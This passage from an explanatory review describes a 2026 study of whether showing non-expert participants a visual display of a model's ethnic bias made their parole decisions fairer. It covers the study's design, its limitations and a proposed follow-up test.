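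### Showing people the model's group bias

An auditor could show people a direct measure of a model's bias instead of expecting them to infer it from highlighted features. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people who were not experts in criminal justice. Each participant decided parole cases alone, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the model's ethnic bias.

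To separate the participants' bias from bias in the records, the researchers copied each criminal history across both sexes and two ethnic groups. With the display, participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but they were only marginally fairer than with recommendations that had no display.

The recommendations were balanced, so much of the improvement over unaided decisions may have come from good advice. The researchers generated the bias displays from random numbers rather than a real model, and showed equal numbers of high-bias and low-bias ones. The experiment therefore tests whether a warning about bias changes people's decisions, but not whether an accurate warning helps them correct a biased model.

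Daish and colleagues could test this with models that have known group disparities. For models trained to ignore a sensitive feature, the most useful comparison would be between readers who see only the attributions and readers who also see each group's true approval and error rates. If readers who saw only the attributions accepted more of the models with large disparities, the difference would directly show how much a missing highlight misleads people.
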